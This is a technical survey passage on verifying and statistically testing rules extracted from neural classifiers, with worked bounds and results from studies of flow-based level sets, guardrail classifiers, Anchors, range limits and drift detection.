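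The rule holds for all normal inputs in the box. Since x₁ is never negative there, an input is normal if

x₁ + |x₂ − x₁| ≤ 3.89

If x₂ is at least x₁, the score is at least 2. Otherwise, x₁ is at least as large as the gap x₁ − x₂, because x₂ is not negative. The inequality then implies that twice the gap is at most 3.89, so the gap is at most 1.945 and the score is at least 0.055.

This proof depends on q. For q = 0.95, the radius is 4.74, and the input (2.3, 0) becomes normal although its score is −0.3. The rule holds for r up to 4, which corresponds to q ≈ 0.908. A certifier could search for the largest q for which the rule holds and report it, since a rule that fails just above 90 percent offers much less protection than one that holds at 99.9 percent.

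### What the VeriFlow experiments proved

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained one flow per digit on 10 by 10 pixel images and combined the flows with simple classifiers that were about 90 percent accurate. In the experiment where the flow replaced noise with recognisable sevens and eights, they used a level set with q = 0.01, so the search covered only the most typical 1 percent of each digit's distribution.

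A second experiment tested for overconfidence on unusual images. Without the flow, the verifier again found noise that the classifier confidently labelled as a digit, whereas with the flow it found odd-looking zeros and nines. These are more informative to a developer because the label is reasonable and only the confidence is too high. The paper first describes the search region as the band between the 90 and 99 percent level sets and later as the 1 percent set, so it is unclear which inputs the verifier searched.

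Both experiments found counterexamples, which is easier than proving that none exist. For the proofs, the researchers checked that a classifier labels every image in part of the 1 percent set as a zero. They used only part of the set because ERAN, one of their two verifiers, needed a starting region of a different shape. ERAN and the other verifier, an exact solver called Marabou, both finished within seconds for classifiers with up to 15 layers. On a larger region, however, Marabou reached its 200-second time limit, while ERAN verified the region in 20 milliseconds.

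These proofs are still far from what a rule certificate needs. With a Laplace base in 100 dimensions, raising q from 0.01 to 0.9 increases the ball's radius from about 78 to about 113, which multiplies its volume by about 10¹⁶. Network flow records with eight features would be a much easier target, but none of the experiments used such data.

The Laplace base doesn't seem to make the density model worse. On full-size images of handwritten digits, it fitted held-out data better than a Gaussian base. It also did better on two of three artificial two-feature datasets, and did worse on the one made of round clusters.

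### Corners and corridors in the level set

Abu Zaid and colleagues observed that solvers tend to return points from the corners of the latent ball, and that these often produce unrealistic images even when q is 0.01. At such a corner, one latent coordinate is 78 and the other 99 are 0. The largest coordinate in a random sample from the same base distribution is typically around 5, so the flow has not learned to map these corners to realistic inputs.

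They reduced the problem by using a different base distribution, which keeps the sum of the coordinates' absolute values small in any number of dimensions. This moves the corners closer to the centre, but it also moves typical samples closer. At a corner, one coordinate still accounts for the whole sum, while in a typical sample with 100 dimensions the largest coordinate accounts for about 5 percent.

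A certifier could instead cut off the corners by also requiring each latent coordinate to lie between −12 and 12. These constraints are linear, so the same solvers can handle them. With a Laplace base in 100 dimensions, they exclude at most 0.06 percent of samples.

The latent points of real inputs may not follow the base distribution exactly. For one digit, the researchers found that the sums of absolute values varied more in the data than they would under the Laplace distribution. A level set meant to hold 90 percent of real inputs may therefore hold more or less than that. The certifier can correct this with the calibration method for novelty tests, using the sum |z₁| + … + |z_d| as the score and r as the threshold.

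Calibration can't fix every error in the region's shape. A flow is continuous and the latent ball is a single connected piece, so VeriFlow's normal region is always a single piece. If normal traffic forms two separate patches, a region that covers both must include a corridor between them. The corridor may be so thin that random samples almost never land in it, but a verifier searches all of it. Fitting a separate flow to each patch, as the researchers did for each digit, avoids this problem if someone knows how to divide the data.

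### Earlier preconditions built from generators

VeriFlow followed several attempts to define realistic inputs as the outputs of a generative network. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into images. They proposed measuring how often a classifier correctly labels an image from a GAN trained on one digit, and how often it also correctly labels all images generated from nearby noise. Checking one such neighbourhood took up to a few minutes, and a good estimate needs tens of thousands of these checks. They therefore used sampling to estimate only how often single images were labelled correctly, and searched for neighbourhoods containing a mislabelled image.

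The eight classifiers all scored above 99 percent on ordinary test images. They scored between 97.8 and 99.6 percent on images from GANs trained on the standard digits, and between 92.8 and 97.7 percent on images from GANs also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of the errors may come from the GANs rather than the classifiers, since five people who looked at 100 generated images correctly identified only 96.

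Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, proved properties of generated images instead of sampling them. Their generator takes a real image and produces versions of it with changes such as different brightness or more fog. A latent variable controls the change, and δ limits its size. The verifier checks whether the classifier keeps the correct label for every latent value within that limit. The table gives the number of images for which the verifier found a proof, out of 100 that the classifier labelled correctly.

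| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, handwritten digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation, handwritten digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear, handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Each proof covers a continuous range of changes to a single image, which a test set cannot do, but a rule covers a whole box of inputs.

Generators of this type usually have far fewer latent dimensions than input dimensions, so their outputs form a thin surface. A rule with this surface as its precondition excludes a real flow that differs from the surface by one byte. VeriFlow has as many latent dimensions as features, so its level set has volume and includes such small deviations. One can also run VeriFlow backwards on any input to check whether the level set covers it, which is difficult with a GAN.

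### Conditions on neurons

A certifier can use the classifier's own neurons to describe where a rule should hold, instead of training a density model. Prophecy, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, does this by running the network on many examples and recording which neurons in a chosen layer are active, or their exact values. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each path in the tree that leads to a single output becomes a rule.

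To prove a rule, the tool draws one box around the training inputs that match it and another around the values those inputs produce in the chosen layer. It then uses Marabou to check, for each other class, whether any input in the first box with layer values in the second gives that class a higher score. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the layer's box to the values of one example, and then narrows the input box to that example too. The last step always succeeds, but the proof then covers only one input.

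In a demonstration on handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 5 matched 4,332 training images, and the solver Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 matched 917 images. Marabou ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, after 20 minutes in total.

The successful proof is less impressive than it looks because the rule for 5 nearly restates its conclusion. The rule concerns a layer with ten neurons, which appears to be the output layer. One of its conditions requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, and others keep the score for every other digit except 9 below 1,800. The solver therefore only had to show that the score for 9 was below the score for 5. The rule for 2 concerns an earlier layer, which may explain why it was harder to prove.

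The input box is also a weak definition of normal. A box drawn around thousands of digit images also contains many images that are just noise. The conditions on the layer exclude some of these, but the inputs that remain may not look like digits. The proof holds for every input in both boxes, but it doesn't cover a normal image with one pixel slightly outside its range.

Rules on neurons can still make other proofs easier. To prove that all inputs meeting condition A give output B, a certifier can look for a condition σ on a hidden layer, then prove that A implies σ and σ implies B. Each proof involves only part of the network. A could be a VeriFlow level set combined with an extracted box.

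For large models, the tool has so far produced rules but no proofs. Gopinath and colleagues used it to predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, would misclassify a car or a truck. The tool took 263,168 neuron values per image and found rules that were always right on the training images. On other images, one rule for correct classifications was right 67 percent of the time, and one rule for errors was right only 36 percent of the time.

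### Guardrails and other parts of language models

*Beyond Red-Teaming*, the study of guardrail classifiers mentioned earlier, verifies only the last step because large models are hard to verify. A language model converts the prompt into a list of numbers, and the classifier computes their weighted sum and flags the prompt if the sum is high enough. As in interval propagation, the worst value of each number is at one of its limits, so the certifier can check a whole box by evaluating a single corner, however many dimensions the box has.

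Here the precondition is "harmful" instead of "normal". The researchers built their boxes from the internal representations of 10,000 toxic prompts and rotated them to fit the data more tightly. They tested classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample.

Boxes failed because some of the toxic prompts used to build them had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for flagging. Any box that contains such a prompt must fail, so running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have been enough to refute agreement. The failure provides no evidence about whether boxes around correctly flagged prompts would pass.

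The researchers also fitted Gaussian mixtures to the same representations and calculated how much of each mixture the classifier flags.

| Classifier | Share flagged, balanced threshold | Share flagged, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

These figures are probabilities under the fitted mixture, not proofs that cover a region. The BERT result also shows how much they depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the figure to 100 percent, but the share of flags that were correct on test prompts fell from 93 to 63 percent.

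Llama-3.1-8B separated toxic from harmless test prompts best, with an AUROC of 0.994, but a single box contained only 23 percent of new toxic prompts. Even a successful proof for that box would have left out most of them, and it would have covered only the kinds of harm represented in the 10,000 prompts.

Other researchers verify readable substitutes for parts of a language model, which is closer to rule extraction. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a layer's values, and transcoders reproduce its computation, using a small number of active features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove an upper bound on the difference between such a substitute and the model over a set of paraphrases. For GPT-2, the bound was larger in later layers. The largest differences found by direct search were also larger in those layers, so loose bounds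 cannot be the only cause.

Retraining a substitute to have tight bounds lowered the proven limit by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the substitute's 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 under paraphrasing. The substitute may not be the cause, since GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

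Their proofs also depend on a finite sample. Verifiers cannot yet propagate a set of paraphrases through the whole model, so the researchers drew a convex hull around the values that sampled paraphrases produced at each layer. The proofs do not cover paraphrases whose values fall outside the hull. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do propagate a bounded set of inputs through transformer blocks to certify statements such as which words receive the most attention.

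### Checking every input

If the inputs are discrete and few enough, the certifier can check every one, without a density model or a sample. The rule from IDSForge in the first section allows 2,534 combinations of packet length and packet count. If a classifier used only those two features, rounded to whole numbers, running it on all 2,534 combinations would prove agreement or find a counterexample. A rule that allows 20 values for each of eight features covers about 26 billion inputs, which would take about seven hours to check at a million evaluations per second. Exhaustive checking would not work for a rule that leaves features unconstrained.

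Understanding how a network works can make an exhaustive proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs count as normal. The task is a simple rule, and the proofs establish a minimum share of inputs on which the network follows it.

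The researchers found that the network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to. They also proved that the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three distinct numbers, so the proof only has to check the simpler ones. For the input (5, 12, 40, 7), the simpler inputs all contain 40, end in 7, and use at most one of 5 and 12. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation of how the network works.

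| Proof | Proven accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs lose more accuracy because the explanation is only approximately right. The attention mechanism multiplies four matrices, and each is close to a simple pattern with small deviations. When the researchers simplified all four, the proven accuracy fell to almost zero because they had to assume that the deviations combine in the worst possible way, which they mostly do not do in the real network.

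*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations of a network's mechanism, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Researchers had to write the early proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a network that describes the values in many layers of a model with one shared set of features. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most its Lipschitz constant, then adds its own error. If each constant is 2, an error in the first layer can be about a thousand times larger ten layers later.

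The bounds are therefore useful within single layers but still vacuous for a complete language model, even one with only 33 million parameters. Even a useful bound for a complete model would cover only its performance on a fixed dataset, so language models still need some definition of normal inputs.

### If the density model is wrong

The main objection to VeriFlow and similar methods is that a proof restricted to a learned region is only as good as the model that defines the region. But that model's two kinds of error have different effects.

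If the region R includes strange inputs, a successful proof still holds for all the normal ones. The extra inputs can only make the proof harder or produce irrelevant counterexamples. Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, which is useful only when verification fails.

If R leaves out normal inputs, the proof can succeed even though the classifier fails on them, and there is no counterexample to inspect. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit. Both led to much the same assessment of every classifier, so the choice of sample mattered little. But both sets came from the same source, so the GANs could miss the same normal inputs. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the GANs' training data lowered the measured accuracy of most classifiers by several points.

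Held-out data can measure how much R leaves out. Suppose a certifier shows with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of the normal inputs matching a rule lie outside R, and a solver proves that the classifier agrees with the rule on the rest. Then, with the same confidence, the classifier disagrees with the rule on at most 1 percent of matching normal inputs. This holds however badly the density model fits, as long as the held-out inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. As before, the 1 percent must be a share of the inputs that match the rule, because if the rule matches 2 percent of traffic, 1 percent of all traffic could be half of its matches.

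Testing 300 fresh matching inputs without finding a disagreement would support the same 1 percent limit, with no density model or solver. The proof is therefore worth the extra work only if the certifier needs more than a failure rate. It guarantees that every failure on an input matching the rule lies outside R, where a program can detect it. This guarantee still holds if some kinds of traffic become more common, or if an attacker searches R for an input on which the classifier and the rule disagree. A failure rate measured on past traffic is not guaranteed to hold in either case.

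Certifiers can also avoid relying on a single density model. If a solver proves agreement on two regions separately, the rule and the network agree on every input in either region. One region could be a VeriFlow level set and the other a union of small boxes around real examples, which would include unusual inputs to which the flow assigns low density. Each additional region makes it less likely that a normal input falls outside all of them, and certifiers can estimate the reduction using held-out data.

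## Testing and guarding rules that cannot be proved

When a solver runs out of time before settling whether a rule holds, the certifier can still test the rule on fresh normal inputs and bound how often it fails. The bound covers only inputs like the ones tested, so the operator also needs guards that stop the rule from deciding unfamiliar inputs and raise an alarm when the traffic changes.

### Testing each rule on fresh inputs

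1. Fix the rules, the network and the definition of normal.
2. Draw inputs that played no part in building or choosing the rules, and discard any outside the normal region.
3. For each rule, count the inputs that match it and the matches on which the network's output differs from the rule's.
4. Find the largest failure rate at which so few disagreements would still have a probability of at least δ/G. Here G is the number of rules, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the bounds is too low.
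5. Certify the rules whose bound is within the target.

Step 4 gives the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. Dividing δ by G is the Bonferroni correction. It works even when rules overlap, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

Suppose there are 200 rules, the target is a failure rate of 1 percent, and all the bounds should hold together with 95 percent confidence. Each bound may then be wrong with probability 0.05/200, or 0.00025. Each rule therefore needs 826 matches without a disagreement, since 0.99⁸²⁶ is just below 0.00025. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calls this minimum the certification floor. A single rule tested alone would need 299, so testing 200 rules less than triples the number of matches needed per rule. If a rule has one disagreement, it needs 1,071 matches instead of 826.

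Collecting the matches takes more effort, because a rule that matches 0.1 percent of normal inputs needs about 830,000 draws. That is about two hours of traffic on a network with ten million flows a day. Nobody has to label the flows, because the test only compares the rule with the neural network. Flows picked at random from several weeks of records make a better sample than two consecutive hours of traffic. The certifier may keep drawing until a rule has a set number of matches, but must not stop because there have been few disagreements.

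Very large rule sets are harder to test. With 15,850 rules, the number IDSForge needed for one dataset, each rule needs 1,261 clean matches. If the rules don't overlap, the average rule matches at most one flow in 15,850, so testing even an average rule takes about 20 million draws. The certifier could test rare rules as a group, but the bound would then apply only to the group. A rule that supplies 0.5 percent of the group's matches could fail every time without pushing the group's failure rate above 1 percent.

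The certifier can avoid the correction by ordering the rules before the test, testing each at the full 5 percent level, and stopping at the first rule that doesn't pass. A bad rule can be certified only if the first bad rule in the list passes, which happens with probability at most 5 percent. Each rule then needs only 299 clean matches, but one unlucky result near the top leaves all later rules uncertified. Balaji used a similar fixed order to set thresholds for accepting a language model's answers. With a target error rate of three quarters of the model's overall rate, the fixed order raised the average share of accepted answers from 5 to 16 percent.

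### Certificates that are rarely issued

The 95 percent confidence also counts the tests that end without a certificate, and those can't be wrong. An operator acts only on certificates that someone has issued. If a procedure issues one with probability P, then the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as

δ/P

With δ = 5 percent, this limit is 10 percent if half of all tests lead to a certificate, and 100 percent if only one test in twenty does.

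In the worst case, every certificate issued is wrong even though the statistical guarantee holds. This happens if each of the 200 rules disagrees with the network on slightly more than 1 percent of its matches. Each rule then passes with a probability of at most 0.00025, so at most 5 percent of tests of all 200 rules certify any rule.

Balaji found the same pattern in simulations where the true error rates were known. In one setting, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4 percent of 20,000 trials, and 69 percent of those certificates were wrong. In another, where the score better separated right answers from wrong ones and the target was looser, it issued a certificate in 56 percent of trials, and only 0.3 percent were wrong. The wrong certificates were usually close to the truth, with a median error rate 4 to 12 percent above the target in nearly all settings. In experiments with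 real language models and 67 to 158 calibration problems, the procedure issued a certificate in at most a tenth of trials for 15 of 21 combinations of model and score.

A certifier can reduce this problem by collecting enough data for good rules to pass. A rule that fails on 0.1 percent of its matches, a tenth of what the target allows, has only a 44 percent chance of passing with 826 matches, because the test then allows no disagreements. With 2,000 matches the test allows up to six, and the same rule passes 99.5 percent of the time. The certificate should report both the bound and the probability that a good rule would pass.

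### How Anchors estimates precision

If too few real inputs match a rule, a program can generate more. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) does this to find a rule that explains a single prediction. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition that the input satisfies. For each candidate rule, it generates altered versions of the input that still meet the rule's conditions, runs the model on them, and measures the candidate's precision, which is the share of predictions that stay the same. It spends most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank, keeps the best one and repeats. It stops when the samples show with enough statistical confidence that the precision exceeds a set level, which was 95 percent in the published experiments.

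The guarantee therefore depends on how the tool alters inputs. For tabular data, it fixes the values named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from another record. On census data, a rule about people who never married could be tested on a row that also lists the person as a husband. On network traffic, a flow could have a mean packet length greater than its maximum packet length. For images, the tool keeps some patches and puts another picture behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call this "quite unrealistic" and show images with parts of a beagle under water and in the sky.

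A model may behave differently on altered rows than on normal inputs, so a precision of 99 percent on altered rows doesn't limit the failure rate on real traffic, which could be higher or lower than 1 percent.

### Checking Anchors with solvers and counters

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to search for counterexamples to these rules. The models were boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. In a simple example about animals, Anchors explained why the model called a pit viper a reptile:

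no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins ⇒ reptile

A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule has no condition on the tail, which the model uses to identify amphibians. The solver repaired the rule by dropping the conditions on hair and teeth and requiring a backbone, a tail, no legs and no feathers.

A counterexample shows that a rule can fail but not how often. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated the rate for binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden outputs are all 1 or −1. Such a network can be translated into a logical formula. A program called a model counter can use the formula to estimate how many possible inputs match a rule and how many of those get the stated output. Dividing the second count by the first gives the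 rule's estimated precision over all possible inputs. Anchors reported an average precision of about 99 percent on all three datasets. The table shows how far the estimates from model counting differed from that figure, along with the solver's results for the boosted trees.

| Dataset | Rules with a counterexample (boosted trees) | Average gap in precision (binarized networks) | Gap close to the explained input |
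|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 34 points | 20 points |
| Reoffending | 99.4% | 25 points | 21 points |
| Loans | 3.0% | 13 points | 8 points |

In the last column, the counter included only inputs that match the rule and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

These counts are approximate. The counter adds random constraints, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If 50 remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2¹², or 204,800. With the settings used, the counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80 percent probability, which is too loose to tell a precision of 99 percent from one of 65 percent. Narodytska and colleagues relied instead on earlier measurements, where the typical error was about 4 percent. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized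 Neural Networks* (2025) presents a counter that handles these networks directly and produces a certificate that a separate program can check.

The counts also give every combination of features the same weight, however unlikely it is. So the gaps show that precision depends heavily on the choice of inputs, but they don't show that Anchors was wrong by 34 points on real people. A certifier could count only the inputs in the normal region if a logical formula can describe that region, a problem that Narodytska and colleagues left open.

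Counting is most useful when such constraints exclude nearly all random inputs. Otherwise, sampling may be enough. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) reports that the two methods gave similar results for precision thresholds up to 97 percent.

Neither method replaces the test on fresh inputs when the certificate is about normal traffic. Anchors can generate candidate rules, and a solver or counter can find those that fail badly before anyone uses real data to test them.

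### Keeping rules within the ranges seen in training

The test covers normal inputs, but a rule in use will also match abnormal ones. The strictest guard is to run the detector on every input and apply a rule only if the input is in the normal region. The guarded rule satisfies containment by construction, so only agreement needs a test or a proof. But the detector must keep running, and many operators extract rules to avoid that.

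Range limits are another guard, and they take less computation. Like isolation forests, ordinary tree rules treat a value far beyond the training data the same as the largest value in it. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) corrects this in FERL, a method that learns rules directly from data. Each condition in a FERL rule has a strength between 0 and 1, and the product of these strengths determines how strongly the rule fires. FERL also records the range of each tested feature among the training examples that reached that point in the tree. The condition works as usual within this range, but beyond it the strength falls to zero over a distance equal to the range's width. For example, if durations ran from 0 to 60 seconds, the condition has zero strength at 120 seconds or more.

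If a rule is below full strength, FERL counts the shortfall as ignorance instead of evidence for a class. If no rule fires, it returns every class as possible, which amounts to abstaining.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested the effect of the limits by switching them on and off in the same trained trees. They used the total strength of the rules as the score and measured AUROC, where guessing gives 50 percent.

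| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on out-of-range inputs, 7 datasets | 47.03% | 99.29% |
| Average rule strength on those inputs | 100% | 7.28% |
| Classification accuracy, 30 datasets | 82.00% | 81.99% |

The abnormal inputs in this test lay outside the training data by design, so a range check should catch nearly all of them. The more useful result is that the limits barely reduced accuracy. They also require no retraining, so a certifier could add similar limits to extracted rules.

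Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez state that the result doesn't extend to new classes whose features stay within the known ranges. An attack made of ordinary packet sizes and durations would still trigger the rules. For such cases, FERL has a separate score that takes the features a rule doesn't test and compares them with their averages and spreads in the training data. They evaluated the score by leaving one class out of training at a time and treating it as abnormal. The score reached an AUROC of 77.7 percent, about the same as nearest-neighbour distance (77.4 percent). With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of inputs from the known classes, it rejected only 36.5 percent of inputs from the left-out class.

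The score also ignores correlations between features. In the earlier example where packet count and total bytes rise together, it would treat a flow with many packets and few bytes much like one with many of both. Detecting such flows requires a detector that models the features jointly.

### Watching how often each rule matches

Traffic can also change so gradually that no single input looks strange. De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for such changes by counting how often each rule matches. They split the training data into 50 batches of 5,000 inputs and record the share of each batch that matches each rule. They then compare the batches with one another to find the normal range of differences in these shares. The program reports a shift if a new batch differs from most of the training batches by an amount outside this range.

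One measure of the difference is the sum of the absolute changes in each rule's share of inputs. If three rules matched 40, 30 and 10 percent of inputs in training and now match 25, 30 and 25 percent, the difference is 0.15 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.30. Another measure is mutual information, which describes how closely two sets of numbers are related. The standard version doesn't change when two rules swap their shares, but a modified version adds weights that take the differences into account.

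One test used rules that predict faults in aircraft engines, learned from one set of engines and applied to three others. The program reported a shift for all three. On the set with the smallest shift, the rules still worked, missing 27 percent of faults compared with 22 percent on the original engines. On the other two, they missed more than 99.8 percent. The size of the shift can therefore help an operator decide how urgently to respond, although three cases are little evidence. The program also detected a shift when attackers used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to hide a kind of traffic that was not in the training data.

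Detectors that judged one input at a time did poorly on these datasets, even when their training included examples of the changed data. When the same detectors were given the match rates of whole batches, they separated old and new data perfectly. Much of this advantage probably comes from averaging over 5,000 inputs, which makes small changes visible, rather than from the rules themselves.

Monitoring inputs in batches can also miss rare events. In the engine test, at least 200 of the 5,000 inputs had to come from the new engines before the weighted measure left its normal range. An attacker who sends a few dozen flows would go unnoticed. Using smaller batches makes it possible to detect changes sooner, but the results vary more. Shares from 1,000 inputs fluctuate about 2.2 times as much as shares from 5,000, and De Bernardi and colleagues got many false alarms with batches of 1,000.

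Match rates can also stay constant while flows move within a box towards a corner where the rule is wrong, so the operator should keep comparing the rules with the network. The operator should also record the share of inputs that match no rule.

### What a test is worth after the traffic changes

It is possible to bound the effect of a change in advance. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, measure the change by the smallest average distance one would have to move the old inputs to turn them into the new ones. If this distance is at most ρ and the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then

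average loss after the change ≤ average loss before + ρL

The bound assumes that the correct output for each input stays the same. Agreement between the rule and the network meets this condition because both are fixed. But a disagreement counts as 0 or 1 and jumps at the network's decision threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The certifier has to use a gradual penalty instead, such as one that rises from 0 to 1 as the network's score falls from 0.5 above the threshold to the threshold.

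For the small network in the earlier example, whose score has a Lipschitz constant of 5, this penalty has a constant of 10. If the penalty averaged 1 percent in the test and the matching flows have since moved by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.01 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.03, or 3 percent. For packet lengths up to 1,500 bytes, a move of 0.002 is only three bytes. The distance is also hard to estimate from samples when there are many features.

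Repeating the test on recent traffic is simpler. If the operator retests all 200 rules every week for a year and wants all the bounds to hold at once, each rule needs 1,219 clean matches a week instead of 826.

A model that can abstain may also reveal a change in its inputs by becoming less certain. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez configured FERL to return a set of classes that contains the right one 90 percent of the time, then added noise to every feature. When the noise was as large as each feature's normal spread, the average set grew from 1.35 to 4.10 classes and contained the right one 77.3 percent of the time. A standard conformal method applied to the same model still returned sets of about one class, which contained the right one only 55.0 percent of the time. FERL also missed its target, but an operator could have noticed the larger sets without needing any labeled data.

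Attackers can invalidate a tested error rate, even when ordinary traffic doesn't change, by trying many inputs and using the one that looks best. Balaji simulated this by generating 32 answers to each problem and keeping the one with the highest score. The procedure still issued certificates in four cases, and in three of them the error rate among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the certified limit.

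### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Normal inputs change over time, so a fixed threshold slowly becomes wrong. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports experiments on images, text and documents in which a threshold meant to flag 10 percent of normal inputs flagged 19.4 percent, because normal inputs varied by different amounts than in training. Letting the detector update itself on incoming data to correct for this drift can do more harm than the drift itself.

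Some detectors keep a bank of abnormal examples and add the strangest inputs from each new batch. When a batch contains nothing abnormal, they add the strangest normal inputs instead. Similar normal inputs then look more abnormal, so the detector is more likely to add those too. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in the bank, and suppose that the next entry is wrong with probability a + bρ. If b is below 1, the share settles where ρ = a + bρ, at

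ρ = a/(1 − b)

With a = 0.045 and b = 0.5, 9 percent of the bank ends up wrong. Balachandran measured values of b around 0.95, and with the same a, 90 percent of the bank would end up wrong. If b reaches 1, the whole bank becomes wrong.

In the experiments, more than 90 percent of the "abnormal" examples were actually normal when real anomalies were rare and came in bursts. AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the same detector without updates. Detectors that instead added accepted inputs to a bank of normal examples lost 2.6 points.

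Balachandran breaks the loop by comparing each candidate with a fixed reserve of normal examples that the detector never updates. With this check, the share of wrong entries stayed below 11.2 percent. However, the updates didn't improve detection, so an operator could switch them off and avoid rechecking the rules after each one. IDSForge's updates are less prone to this loop because an operator first confirms that the flows are benign.

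The threshold may still need to change. Balachandran's method estimates how much of the recent unlabelled traffic could be abnormal, then recalculates the threshold from that traffic. It kept false alarms below 10 percent in all 1,695 tested cases with drift, but its stricter threshold typically caught about two thirds of the abnormal inputs that the best threshold would have caught.

No method without labels can avoid such a loss entirely. Suppose 5 percent of flows are attacks that look exactly like the strangest 1 percent of normal flows. Then 5.95 percent of all traffic looks strange. The same traffic could arise without any attacks if normal behaviour had changed. A detector with a false-alarm limit of 1 percent could then flag only about one strange flow in six. Since the detector can't tell the two situations apart, it must flag the same share in both, so it catches at most 17 percent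 of the attacks.

A few labels are enough to tell the situations apart. Suppose the operator picks ten of the strange flows at random and an expert who can recognise an attack labels them. In the first situation, the chance that all ten are harmless is less than one in ten million.
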